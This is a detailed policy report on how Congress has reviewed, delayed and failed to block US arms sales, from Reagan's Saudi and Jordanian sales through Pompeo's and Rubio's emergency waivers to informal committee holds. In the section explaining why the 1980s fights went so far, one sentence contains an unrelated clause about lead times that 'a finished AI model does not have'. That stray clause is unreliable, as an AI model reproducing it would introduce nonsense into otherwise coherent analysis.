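Commercial sales attract even less opposition. They were worth $200.8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with $117.9 billion for government-to-government sales, but only 27 of the 298 resolutions cite the provision that covers them. This is likely in part because the public hears about them too late. The law requires the State Department to publish notices of these sales "in a timely manner", but the Federal Register (2026) printed one from July 2, 2025, on February 17, 2026. Even a 30-day review would have ended more than six months earlier.

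## The Saudi and Jordanian arms sales of 1981 to 1986

Congress came closest to blocking arms sales in three fights during Ronald Reagan's presidency, two over Saudi Arabia and one over Jordan. It narrowly failed to stop either Saudi sale. It prevailed on Jordan, but the law it passed only postponed the sale. The first fight came before *INS v. Chadha* and the other two after it, so the opponents faced different rules each time.

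### Radar planes for Saudi Arabia, 1981

In April 1981 the White House announced that it would sell Saudi Arabia five AWACS aircraft, modified Boeing 707s whose radar can track enemy planes from hundreds of miles away. They were part of an $8.5 billion package that also included aerial tankers, ground radars, air-to-air missiles and extra fuel tanks for the F-15 fighters the Saudis had already ordered. *The AWACS Sale* (1981), a Heritage Foundation paper written during the fight over the sale, calls the package the largest arms deal in history.

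The fuel tanks were awkward for the administration. President Jimmy Carter had got the F-15 sale through the Senate in 1978, by 54 votes to 44, partly by assuring senators that the United States would not extend the planes' range. Opponents now treated that assurance as a test of whether Congress could believe presidents about arms sales. They also feared that Saudi Arabia might follow Iran, where the 1979 revolution had given a hostile government access to advanced American weapons.

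Senate Majority Leader Howard Baker and Senator Paul Laxalt, both Republicans, advised Reagan to delay the formal notice until he had the votes, according to Time's *Will the AWACS Deal Fly?* Meanwhile, 54 senators, 20 of them Republicans, signed a letter in June urging Reagan to cancel the sale, and 224 representatives went on record against it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Majority on Hill urges an end to AWACS deal* (1981).

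Reagan sent the formal notice on October 1. The House rejected the sale on October 14 by 301 votes to 111, and the next day the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 8 against it. The law still let Congress block a sale with a concurrent resolution, which Reagan could not veto, so he needed the votes of half the Senate.

Reagan lobbied senators one at a time. Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican and a leading opponent, wanted continued American control over the planes and assurances about Israel's security. On the day of the committee vote, Reagan called to tell him that a letter to senators would include these assurances, and Pressler voted with the administration, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Votes 9-8 Against Sale of AWACS*.

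Reagan sent the letter on October 28, the day of the floor vote. He promised to hand over the planes only after certifying to Congress in writing that six conditions had been met. But Secretary of State Alexander Haig had testified on October 5 that the Saudis had accepted a list of restrictions, and the two lists overlap a good deal.

| Condition in Reagan's letter of October 28 | On Haig's list of October 5? |
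|---|---|
| Security: an agreed plan, safeguards as strict as America's own, continual U.S. inspection, no maintenance by other countries, software remains U.S. property | Mostly, but with "periodic" inspections |
| Saudi Arabia shares all the information the planes collect | Yes |
| No access for other countries without both governments' consent; screening of Saudi staff | Mostly, without the screening |
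| Flights only inside Saudi Arabia and only for defense, unless both governments agree otherwise | Yes |
| A command structure that guarantees the other commitments | No |
| The sale helps regional security, and peace efforts have succeeded or made significant progress with substantial Saudi help | No |

The final weeks of lobbying therefore added the last two conditions, some tighter wording and the duty to certify. Reagan also promised to make any later changes "only with Congressional participation". The Saudis had accepted the other terms by the fifth day of the review period. The review may still have influenced those terms, because the administration had delayed the notice for months to consult Congress.

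The Senate upheld the sale by 52 votes to 48. Every senator voted, so at least six of the 54 who signed the June letter must have changed sides. Three more votes against the sale would have defeated it. The letter wasn't the only reason for the switches. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt was assassinated on October 6, and support for the sale grew afterwards, according to the Heritage paper. Roger Jepsen, an Iowa Republican, attributed his last-minute switch partly to pressure from constituents, according to The Press' *Senate swings to Reagan* (1981).

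A defeat might not have stopped the sale either. The Justice Department's *Congressional Disapproval of AWACS Arms Sale* (1981), an opinion dated the day of the vote, advised that Reagan could treat a concurrent resolution as having no legal effect. It added that he could declare an emergency, or find the sale vital to national security under a separate law. The department saw practical problems with declaring an emergency, since the planes would take years to deliver and the threat to Saudi Arabia was not new.

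In August 1985, when the first plane was originally due, Congress wrote the letter's six conditions into law. Section 131 of *Public Law 99-83* (1985) quotes them and requires the President to certify them before handing over the planes. It also requires prompt notice of any changes under consideration.

Reagan certified that the conditions had been met on June 18, 1986, in a letter published by the Reagan Library (1986). For the peace condition, he cited a Saudi peace plan and an Arab summit's endorsement of it, but conceded that Saudi efforts in Lebanon had met with "limited success". Section 131 let the President judge whether he had kept his own promises and gave Congress no vote on his judgment. The technical conditions were specific enough for outsiders to dispute a false certification, but almost any diplomatic activity could satisfy the peace condition.

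### Fighter planes for Jordan, 1985

When Reagan proposed the Jordan sale, Congress could no longer block arms sales by concurrent resolution and had not yet replaced that power. The notice requirement and the 30-day wait still applied, and Mortsolf's *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue* reports that the State Department assured senators of this after *Chadha*. But the fast-track rules in the arms sale law covered only concurrent resolutions, so senators could filibuster a joint resolution as they could an ordinary bill.

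Jordan's King Hussein wanted American weapons to defend his country against Syria. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Asks Aid to Jordan, Stalls on Arms* reported that Reagan asked Congress for economic aid in June 1985 but put off the weapons. More than 80 senators opposed new arms for Jordan before peace talks with Israel began. The August law that covered the AWACS conditions also required the president to certify, in any notice of advanced weapons for Jordan, that Jordan was publicly committed to recognizing Israel and negotiating with it.

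Reagan notified Congress on October 21 of a $1.9 billion arms package for Jordan that included 40 fighter jets and mobile Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. Three days later the Senate voted 97 to 1 for S.J.Res. 228, which barred any valid offer of the advanced weapons before March 1, 1986, unless Jordan and Israel had begun "direct and meaningful" negotiations. The only senator to vote no, Christopher Dodd, wanted to reject the sale outright.

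The House was ready to go further. About 275 members, 15 short of two-thirds of the full House, signed a resolution to reject the sale, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Passes Resolution by 97-1 Vote to Delay Arms Sale to Jordan*. The administration accepted the postponement as preferable to rejection. Reagan (1985) wrote in *Statement of Administration Policy* that the administration had "neither sought nor encouraged" the measure but would not object to it.

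Reagan signed S.J.Res. 228 into law as Public Law 99-162 on November 25, day 35, after the review period had ended. The resolution was still valid because it was ordinary legislation and did not depend on the arms sale law's deadline. It did not prohibit the sale. If nothing else had happened, Reagan could have offered Jordan the weapons on March 1, with or without peace talks. This is why the Congressional Research Service can list it as the only joint resolution on an arms sale ever to become law and still say that Congress has never blocked a sale with one.

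The peace talks didn't start, and the opponents planned a new Senate vote for February 18, expecting at least 75 votes. Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told the White House that they had more than 80 and that Congress would easily override a veto. On January 30 the administration agreed to postpone the sale indefinitely, and the opponents called off their vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Puts Off Arms Sale to Jordan*.

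Secretary of State George Shultz confirmed the agreement in a letter promising 30 days' written notice before any new attempt. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reagan Administration Notifies Congress That It Won't Sell Proposed Arms Package* reported that the letter reached the House just in time to avert a committee vote. The administration did not have to withdraw the proposal and admit defeat, but opponents considered the sale dead.

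### Missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986

On February 12, 1986, Reagan signed the law that made a joint resolution the way to block an arms sale and gave such resolutions the fast-track rules. Its first test was a proposal eight weeks later to sell Saudi Arabia $354 million worth of missiles. The package contained about 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 Stinger launchers with 800 missiles. Opponents worried that terrorists would get hold of some of the Stingers, which are fired from the shoulder and can bring down an aircraft. They also complained that Saudi Arabia had condemned the recent American attack on Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*.

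| Day | Date in 1986 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | April 8 | The administration notifies Congress |
| 28 | May 6 | The Senate votes 73 to 22 to disapprove |
| 29 | May 7 | The House votes 356 to 62 to disapprove |
| 30 | May 8 | The review period ends |
| 42 | May 20 | Saudi Arabia withdraws its request for Stingers |
| 43 | May 21 | Reagan vetoes the resolution |
| 58 | June 5 | The Senate fails to override the veto, 66 to 34 |

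Congress used 29 of its 30 days, leaving no time for a veto or an override. The law forbade an offer if Congress *enacted* a joint resolution within the review period, and by May 8 it had only passed one. Under a strict reading, Reagan could have gone ahead the next day, but he waited for the override vote. He lost little by waiting, because the missiles were not due until 1989 to 1991 and a successful override would have stopped them anyway.

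In a letter to Senate Majority Leader Bob Dole, Reagan (1986) presented the withdrawal of the Stingers as a Saudi decision, which the Saudi ambassador had brought to him the day before the veto. The administration hoped the withdrawal would secure the 34 votes needed to sustain the veto, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reagan Vetoes Congressional Resolution Rejecting the Arms Sale to Saudi Arabia*.

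Reagan's veto got exactly the 34 Senate votes it needed. Even if all five senators who missed the vote in May supported Reagan in June, at least seven others must have switched. The House had passed the resolution with 66 more votes than two-thirds of its full membership, but it never voted on the override because a vetoed measure goes back first to the chamber where it began, and the override failed in the Senate.

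The sale went ahead without the Stingers, at about $265 million, so Congress had cut its value by a quarter. Reagan also promised to notify Congress separately of any new Saudi request for Stingers.

### What Congress got

The five effects look different in each fight.

| Effect | AWACS, 1981 | Jordan, 1985–86 | Saudi missiles, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No | Yes in practice, through the threat of an override | Only the Stingers |
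| Changing terms | Written conditions and a duty to certify them | A condition on peace talks, which Jordan and Israel did not meet | A quarter of the value removed |
| Delay | More than five months between announcement and notice | Four months by law, then indefinite | Four weeks beyond the review period |
| Information | A public Senate hearing and an auditors' report | Little | Little |
| Members on record | All 100 senators and 412 representatives | 98 senators, on a postponement | Both chambers, and the Senate twice |

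The information effect is clearest in the AWACS fight. John Tower, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, opened a hearing by calling it the first public presentation to the Senate of the administration's case for the sale. His committee studied the military and technical questions so that Foreign Relations would have its findings before voting. Congress's auditors published a report on October 5, four days into the review period and nearly six months after the White House had announced the sale.

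The vote on the Jordanian sale was a poor guide to what senators thought of it. Ninety-seven voted to postpone it, which a senator could do whether they hoped to block the sale or hoped it would go ahead in the spring. The votes on the two Saudi sales made it harder for senators to hide their positions.

### Why these fights went so far

Opponents of most arms sales have no organization behind them. But Israel and its American supporters campaigned against the Jordan sale "earlier and harder" than the administration campaigned for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *97-1 Senate Vote Blocks Arms Package for Jordan*. "We started too late," a State Department official said. The White House was busy preparing for a summit with the Soviet Union.

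But the 1986 missile sale makes it hard to credit organized opposition alone. Reagan's veto message, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Veto—S.J. Res. 316* (1986), mentions Israel's decision not to oppose the sale. Even so, opponents got 25 more Senate votes than they had against the AWACS sale.

Throughout this period, Democrats controlled the House and Republicans controlled the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee can keep a disapproval resolution from reaching the floor, but a Democratic majority had less reason to do this for a Republican president. In the Senate, Reagan had allies who could manage the schedule. Baker delayed the AWACS vote by about a week while Reagan was still winning over senators, and Lugar negotiated both the Jordan postponement and the retreat that followed. But party was not the main dividing line. Ten of the 16 Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee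 voted against the AWACS sale.

It also helped that Saudi Arabia could wait. Its AWACS planes would take four years to arrive, and American ones had been stationed in the country since October 1980. The missiles would take three years, and the Saudis already owned missiles of the same types. These lead times, which a finished AI model does not have, meant that a month of argument in Washington hardly affected either delivery. Jordan had less protection, and Hussein took the postponement badly. He told reporters that one would not like to use the word "blackmail", but that if it was blackmail, it was unacceptable.

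### The window or ordinary politics?

Congress might have won these concessions without any review period. Majorities in both chambers opposed the AWACS sale more than three months before the formal notice. Four months before the Jordan notice, enough senators already opposed that sale to override a veto.

Congress could also stop a sale without using the review window. In December 1983 it used a defense spending law to prohibit a sale of towed sonar systems to Spain, according to Mortsolf, even though the review period had passed and production had begun. It repealed the ban the following October.

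The timing of the concessions suggests that an actual or feared shortage of votes mattered more than general unpopularity. Reagan's AWACS letter arrived on the day of the Senate vote, the administration dropped the Stingers the day before the veto, and Shultz's promise reached the House as a committee was about to vote. Similarly, after a House committee voted against selling AWACS planes to Iran in 1977, Carter removed some advanced equipment from the planes and promised closer American oversight.

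Without the window's special rules, the 1981 vote probably would not have happened. The opponents had between 48 and 54 senators, too few to end a filibuster, which takes 60. The ten-hour limit on debate kept supporters of the sale from blocking the vote that way. In 1985 the opponents had so many votes that they managed without a fast track. In 1986 the resolution had 65 sponsors, so it could probably have reached a vote under the ordinary rules, though perhaps not by day 28.

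The formal notice was useful in all three fights because Congress learned from it exactly what the administration meant to sell. Before the 1974 law, Senator Gaylord Nelson had complained that Americans found out about large sales to Persian Gulf countries only after their own media picked up a foreign press report. Without the notice, leaks and announcements might still have revealed much of the Saudi and Jordanian packages, but opponents could not have relied on them.

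The change in the voting threshold also seems to have reduced what Reagan had to offer. In 1981 he needed 50 senators and gave detailed written commitments on how the Saudis would use the planes. In 1986 he needed only 34, and removing one weapon from the package was enough, although far more senators opposed that sale. Under the 1981 rules, the votes of May 6 and 7 would have rejected the whole package. To proceed, Reagan would have had to defy Congress, declare an emergency or find the sale vital to national security.

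## Vetoes and emergency waivers from 2019 to 2026

A President can skip congressional review of an arms sale by declaring an emergency. The Justice Department told Reagan in 1981 that he could try this with the AWACS planes, but he won the Senate vote and didn't need to. For decades presidents used the emergency waiver only a handful of times, according to the Stimson Center. The buyers before 2019 were Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. Since April 2022, secretaries of state have used it on at least nine dates, and the three in 2026 covered about $50 billion in arms.

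### What the President has to declare

The waiver is in Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act, the same section that creates the review period. To use it, the President states in the formal notice to Congress that "an emergency exists" and that national security requires the sale immediately. The government can then issue the offer or the export license the same day. In practice, the Secretary of State makes the decision under authority the President has delegated.

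The President must also give Congress a "detailed justification". According to the Congressional Research Service, it must describe the emergency and discuss the national security interests involved. The Act does not define an emergency or require the President to show that the weapons can arrive soon.

The emergency waiver has no dollar limit either. The separate law on sales "vital" to national security, which the Justice Department also mentioned to Reagan, covers only up to $750 million in cash sales a year and $500 million for any one country, and it requires the President to consult four congressional committees first. In 2026, a single addition to a Kuwaiti order came to $9.3 billion, far above that law's limits, but the emergency waiver could cover it.

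No court appears to have ruled on whether a declared emergency was real. The wording leaves few grounds for a challenge, because the waiting period ends when the President *states* that an emergency exists. A challenger would also have to show a personal injury from the sale, and federal judges are reluctant to question decisions about military aid. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over bulldozers that Israel had bought with American aid, because the case would have required judges to question the decision to grant that aid.

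Congress does not vote on the emergency declaration. Members can still introduce a resolution against each sale, and senators can force a vote on it. But by then the government may have signed a contract that would be expensive to break, and the President, whose administration declared the emergency, can veto any resolution that passes. Congress has therefore voted on several waived sales without settling what counts as an emergency.

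### The 22 transfers of 2019

On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency covering 22 pending arms transfers, worth more than $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Jordan. Pompeo cited "Iranian aggression" and "increasing regional volatility", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*. Opposition to arming the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen had been growing in both parties, and many observers concluded that Pompeo's real aim was to avoid a fight in Congress.

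One of the transfers was an agreement to make parts for Paveway guided bombs in Saudi Arabia. A new production arrangement seems unlikely to help in an emergency that cannot wait 30 days.

| Date in 2019 | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Pompeo declares the emergency | None |
| June 20 | The Senate passes two resolutions against Paveway production and related transfers | 53–45 on each |
| June 20 | The Senate passes the other 20 resolutions together | 51–45 |
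| July 17 | The House passes three of the 22 | Fewer than 240 in favor of each |
| July 24 | President Trump vetoes all three | None |
| July 29 | The Senate fails to override the vetoes | 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41 |

Because so many senators were absent on July 29, each override needed 56 to 58 votes, and the opponents fell 11 or 12 short each time. Even the 53 senators who had voted against the Paveway transfers in June would not have been enough.

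The veto therefore mattered more than the waiver. A normal 30-day review would have ended on June 23, three days after the Senate voted and more than three weeks before the House did. Facing that deadline, the House might have moved faster, as it did in 1986, when it voted the day after the Senate. Even then, Trump could have vetoed the resolutions and avoided an override.

The waiver freed the administration from having to bargain with Congress. In 1986, Reagan faced a hostile Congress and gave up the Stinger missiles to save the rest of his Saudi arms package. There is no sign of a comparable concession in 2019, when the government could sign the contracts while Congress was still arranging its votes.

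The State Department's inspector general reviewed the episode in August 2020, in the same report that counted more than 4,200 transfers too small for Congress to review. The inspector general found that Pompeo had followed the Act's procedure for declaring an emergency, but did not assess whether an emergency existed. The report found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the precision-guided bombs or done enough to reduce it. The procedure requires so little that an official can follow it completely and still skip the kind of assessment that members of Congress would have asked about during a review.

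### The waivers since 2022

The Biden administration used the waiver on five dates, and the second Trump administration had used it on four by May 2026.

| Date of notice | Buyer | What the waiver covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition of types that U.S. forces do not normally use |
| December 8, 2023 | Israel | Tank shells |
| December 29, 2023 | Israel | Artillery shells and related parts |
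| April 29, 2024 | Ukraine | Support for Hawk air defense missiles |
| May 10, 2024 | Ukraine | Three HIMARS rocket launchers |
| February 28, 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers, bombs and guidance kits |
| March 6, 2026 | Israel | Bombs, in a sale of nearly $660 million |
| March 19, 2026 | UAE, Kuwait, Jordan | Radars, missiles, bombs and other arms, $23.9 billion |
| May 1, 2026 | Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar, UAE | Mostly air defense, $25.8 billion |

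The waivers for Israel saved the least time, because the waiting period for sales to Israel and other close allies is only 15 days. The Stimson Center doubted that Israel needed even this short wait waived in December 2023, given its large stocks, its own arms industry and the thousands of American weapons it had already received by other routes. The two sales were worth a little over $250 million together, and the administration had not published its justification for either.

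Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave even less public explanation for the February 2025 waiver, which came three weeks after the administration bypassed an informal hold on other arms for Israel. He named no specific emergency in his announcement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale*.

### Six sales or eleven?

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at American partners across the Gulf. The Congressional Research Service lists six sales under the March 19 waiver: four to the UAE and one each to Kuwait and Jordan. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* reported 11 packages worth more than $23 billion.

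Both counts are right. The Congressional Record for March 19 prints 11 notices, and only six of them are for new sales between governments.

| Kind of notice | Number | Main contents | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New government-to-government sales | 6 | Radars, air-to-air missiles, anti-drone systems, bombs, aircraft support | $16.5 billion |
| Additions to earlier sales | 3 | Higher prices for Patriot missiles, two more Chinook helicopters, guidance kits for bombs | $7.3 billion |
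| Changes to commercial licenses | 2 | Agreements on drones and light attack aircraft | $37 million |
| Total | 11 | | $23.9 billion |

A State Department official gave the Associated Press a different explanation in *US approves $23 billion in arms sales to Arab allies* (2026). The official put the extra sales at $6 billion and said they had not required notice to Congress because they were adjustments to earlier packages or purely commercial. But the Record contains a formal notice for each of the five sales, dated the same day.

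Some of these do not look like emergencies. The largest addition, $5.56 billion for the UAE's Patriot missiles, covered price increases on 962 missiles that Congress had reviewed in 2019 and 2021, with no extra missiles added. In one commercial notice, valued at zero dollars, the American defense company L3Harris sought to add Turkey and seven foreign signatories to an existing agreement on light attack aircraft and extend its term. The war did not create the need for such changes, though they may have been held up for good administrative reasons.

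At least four of the 11 notices have reference numbers from 2024 or 2025, so officials were probably working on them before the war. Mediaite reported that Congress was already reviewing some of the deals but had not yet formally received others.

### Additions to old orders

With the waiver of May 1, the administration again approved more than it had announced. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Approves $25.8 Billion in Weapons Push for Mideast Nations* (2026) put the total at three times the sum disclosed the week before. The earlier figure appears to have covered only the new sales. In the eight notices in the Congressional Record (2026) for May 12, five new sales add up to $8.6 billion, and additions to Patriot orders from Bahrain, Kuwait and the UAE make up the other $17.2 billion.

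The Kuwaiti order grew from $800 million to $10.1 billion. The UAE's grew in stages, which a notice in the Federal Register sets out.

| Date of notice | Change | Total value | Review period |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2019 | Original sale of up to 452 missiles | $2.7 billion | Normal |
| September 28, 2021 | 510 more missiles | $5.9 billion | Apparently normal |
| March 19, 2026 | Higher prices | $11.5 billion | Waived |
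| May 1, 2026 | 750 more missiles and 25 launchers | $17.7 billion | Waived |

Two-thirds of the order's value came from notices six weeks apart, neither of which gave Congress any time to review the change.

Rubio's May emergency declaration also covers "any further amendments specific to the cost, quantity, or requirements" of the listed sales. Read literally, it could let the State Department enlarge any of these orders again, perhaps long after the fighting, without another waiting period. But the Act treats a large enough addition as a separate sale, and the President must state that an emergency requires that sale *immediately*. It is doubtful that a declaration from May 2026 can do this for a purchase that nobody has yet proposed, but no one has tested this.

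Congress still received information when the administration used waivers. The notices give quantities, prices and contractors, and the press used them to correct the administration's totals. But the notices came when the government was already free to sign, which made them much less useful to a member who wanted to change the terms.

### Senate votes since 2020

The UAE sales of 2020 came closest to losing a Senate vote, and they went through the ordinary review. The table gives the roll-call totals on motions to discharge resolutions against sales to four buyers. Each needed a simple majority, and all failed.

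| Date | Buyer and goods | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2020 | UAE: armed drones and munitions; F-35 fighters | 46–50 and 47–49 |
| December 7, 2021 | Saudi Arabia: air-to-air missiles | 30–67 |
| November 20, 2024 | Israel: tank rounds; mortar rounds; guidance kits for bombs | 18–79, 19–78 and 17–80 |
| April 3, 2025 | Israel: bombs and guidance kits, in two resolutions | 15–82 and 15–83 |
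| June 11, 2025 | Qatar and the UAE: one resolution each | About 40 for each, 56 against |
| July 30, 2025 | Israel: bombs; rifles | 24–73 and 27–70 |
| April 15, 2026 | Israel: bulldozers; bombs | 40–59 and 36–63 |

The Senate also rejected resolutions on Egypt in 2022 and Turkey in 2024. Congress appears to have held no further votes on arms sales between April and early December 2026.

Support for blocking sales to Israel more than doubled in a year. Legis1, a legislation-tracking site, describes Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, as the main force behind the campaign, with more than a dozen resolutions since February 2025. The 40 votes on the bulldozers in April 2026 (Voteview, *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 739*, 2026) included a strong majority of Democrats. Responsible Statecraft's *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel* reports that some observers called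 the result historic.

The trend did not visibly change any sale. Both resolutions that day concerned goods Rubio had already released from review. The bulldozers, worth $295 million, were covered by the February 2025 waiver, more than 13 months before the vote. The 12,000 bombs, worth $151.8 million, were part of the March 6 waiver. The Senate defeated both resolutions largely along party lines, according to Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026), so a Republican administration had little reason to worry about the trend. Sixteen days later, Rubio used the waiver again to sell Israel 10,000 guided rockets for $992 million, paid for with American military aid.

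The votes could still matter after an election. Forty senators are ten short of a majority when 99 vote, and one short of the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster against other legislation. But a future Democratic president would have to take the party's new position into account. This effect of putting senators on record could take years to appear.

The Senate failed by two or three votes to block the F-35 sale to the UAE in December 2020. The UAE suspended talks on the purchase a year later, objecting to American technical requirements and limits on how it could use the planes. The close vote may have encouraged American officials to insist on strict terms, but they had their own reasons to protect the F-35's technology, especially from China, so it would be easy to give Congress too much credit for the suspension.

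Members of Congress have also continued to file resolutions against waived sales without getting a vote. One would prohibit the UAE from buying 1,500 small bombs and other munitions under the March 19 waiver.

### How urgent were the sales?

The case for the waiver is strongest when a partner is under attack and using up its weapons. In the March memorandum to Congress, the State Department described hundreds of missile and drone strikes on the UAE, Kuwait and Jordan. Iranian attacks in Kuwait had killed at least seven American service members. Kuwait's Patriot batteries had intercepted more than 150 ballistic missiles, so it presumably needed replacements. By May the list of countries under attack also included Bahrain, Qatar and Israel.

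A thirty-day delay matters in such a war, particularly for anything the United States can ship from its own stocks, as it could with some of Israel's bombs. It may matter even for weapons that contractors have yet to build. In 2026, for example, several countries wanted the same Patriot missiles, and a buyer that signed a month earlier could get them sooner. A delay probably would also have mattered for the ammunition for Ukraine in April 2022, since Russia had invaded only two months before.

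Most of the weapons in the March package could not arrive in time to help against the attacks Rubio cited. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out that only one of the items for the three countries was available for export. The UAE's $4.5 billion radar will need American staff in the country for three years to help with its construction, integration and delivery. In *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls out Trump Admin* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026), Meeks supported the partners' right to defend themselves but accused the administration of "contempt for Congress's oversight authority".

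Elias Yousif, an arms trade specialist at the Stimson Center, concludes that the waivers are "about avoiding scrutiny". Yousif thinks a waiver can't be justified without a crisis, but that a crisis alone is not enough. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, suspects that the administration wants to set a new standard of ignoring Congress whenever it can.

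Meeks objected that the UAE arms the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group responsible for abuses in Sudan's Darfur region. An ordinary review would have given members 30 days to demand assurances about this before the UAE got its bombs and guidance kits. The State Department's memorandum deals with the Iranian threat and does not mention Sudan.

The department made the same argument for all 11 notices. It described the war and declared that it required "overcoming the statutory 30-day Congressional notification timeline", but did not explain how a month's delay would affect any particular sale. The argument holds for interceptors, but it is weak for a radar that will take years to build and does not justify adding signatories to a license.

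A President's own decisions can help create the emergency he cites for a waiver. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who cosponsored Sanders' resolutions, complained that Trump had started the war without Congress and was now using it to send more bombs without Congress. A partner under missile attack needs interceptors no matter who started the war, but a waiver that depends only on the President's statement is weakest as a safeguard in such cases, when Congress has the most reason to want a say.

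Waivers are still rare, used for only two of the 129 government-to-government sales in 2024, but they can cover large sums. Between March 6 and May 1, 2026, Rubio waived review for arms worth nearly half as much as all the government-to-government sales notified in 2025. A ceasefire had paused the war by mid-April, before he issued the largest of the three waivers.

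## Informal holds on arms sales

An informal hold is an objection by a senior committee member that, by custom, stops the State Department from sending Congress the formal notice of an arms sale. When Pompeo declared the 2019 emergency, holds were already blocking 15 of the 22 arms transfers without a vote, six of them for more than a year, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State’s Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). The holds delayed those sales far longer than the Senate's votes against all 22 did.

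### How a hold works

The custom dates from February 18, 1976, when Lieutenant General H.M. Fish, who ran the Pentagon's arms sales agency, wrote to Senator Hubert Humphrey. Fish promised the committees a classified preliminary notice of major sales, though no statute required one. In practice, this notice came 20 days before the formal one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Fish allowed for exceptions in "extraordinary circumstances", but said the Pentagon would then "make every effort to explain the circumstances to the committees".

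In 2012 the State Department formalized the practice as what it calls a tiered review. The committees now get 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the buyer. The notice goes to the chair and the senior minority member of both the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees, according to The Hill's *Meeks says he will greenlight arms sale to Israel*. These four members and their staffs can ask questions and request changes before the members clear the sale. Any of the four can place a hold by refusing to clear it.

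Once all four agree, the department sends the formal notice, which starts the statutory review period of 15 or 30 days. A sale that nobody objects to therefore spends 35 to 70 days in front of Congress, but a hold has no time limit.

Two of the four lawmakers who can place a hold belong to the minority party in their chamber. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cannot force a vote on an arms sale, but under this custom he can block the sale by himself.

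The department could always send the formal notice despite a hold, but it usually waited, partly for diplomatic reasons. Tina Kaidanow, then a senior State Department official, told a House subcommittee in June 2017 that the confidential process let Congress raise concerns while protecting relations with the buyer. She said the department typically extended the review "until we can resolve those concerns" (Stark, 2020, *Should Congress Play a Role in Arms Sales?*).

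Pressure from Congress could also help diplomats. Stark quotes David Satterfield of the State Department telling Senator Todd Young that his efforts had been "exceedingly helpful" in sending a message about getting aid and commercial goods into Yemen. An American official can more easily ask a buyer for a concession when the objection comes from a senator.

### Corker and Menendez

Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced a hold on June 26, 2017, three weeks after Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others cut ties with Qatar. He said he would not clear any more lethal weapons sales to the Gulf states until he saw a path to ending the dispute. He lifted the hold in February 2018, after delaying sales for months, without getting the path he had asked for. The dispute lasted nearly three more years.

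In April 2018 Robert Menendez, then the committee's senior Democrat, began a narrower hold on precision-guided bombs and related equipment for Saudi Arabia and the UAE and asked for more information, according to Good Authority's *Yes, Trump can override Congress and sell weapons to Saudi Arabia*. In June he wrote to the secretaries of state and defense that he feared American policies were "enabling perpetuation of a conflict" in Yemen. Lawmakers from both parties had been freezing arms exports to the Gulf since 2017, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report clears, faults State Department on Mideast* recounts, and Saudi agents' murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018 hardened their opposition.

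Lawmakers cleared air and missile defense systems, which the coalition was unlikely to use in Yemen, but held the bombs. By late March 2019 they had holds on 16 cases for the two countries. The administration never satisfied the objectors, and two months later it released most of the held cases through Pompeo's emergency declaration.

Menendez's hold on F-16 fighters for Turkey ended differently. Turkey had asked for 40 new jets and dozens of upgrade kits in 2021, and the Biden administration supported the sale. Menendez, by then the chairman, refused to clear it, citing Turkey's human rights record and its behavior toward Greece. Turkey was also delaying Sweden's entry into NATO, which turned other senators against the sale. Menendez gave up the chairmanship in September 2023 after prosecutors charged him with corruption. His successor, Ben Cardin, waited for Turkey's parliament to approve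 Sweden's membership, which it did on January 23, 2024. The State Department formally notified Congress of the $23 billion sale three days later.

The timing strongly suggests that the jet sale and Sweden's NATO membership were connected, though the President wanted Sweden in NATO as much as the Senate did. Menendez's own demands, on human rights and Greece, had less visible results. The resolution against the Turkish sale got just 13 votes, and it came a month after the notice, when the senators with real leverage had already used it.

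### Going ahead over a hold

The first Trump administration considered ending the informal notice in 2020. Menendez's spokesman told reporters that this "would be viewed as going nuclear". Andrew Miller, a former State Department official, warned that it could backfire because the administration would lose "an early opportunity to adjust sales" and might face more delay, according to Law & Crime. The next month, a nominee for a top arms control post at the department told senators that he "strongly" supported congressional review. Zengerle of Reuters took this as a sign that the administration might be backing away from the idea.

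The second Trump administration kept the notice and began to ignore the holds.

| Sale | Who objected | Time in informal review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: bombs, guidance kits, missiles and shells, $8.4 billion | Meeks | More than 20 days; one part since October 2024 | Formal notice on February 7, 2025 |
| UAE: helicopters and aircraft parts | Meeks | Not public | Formal notice in May 2025 |
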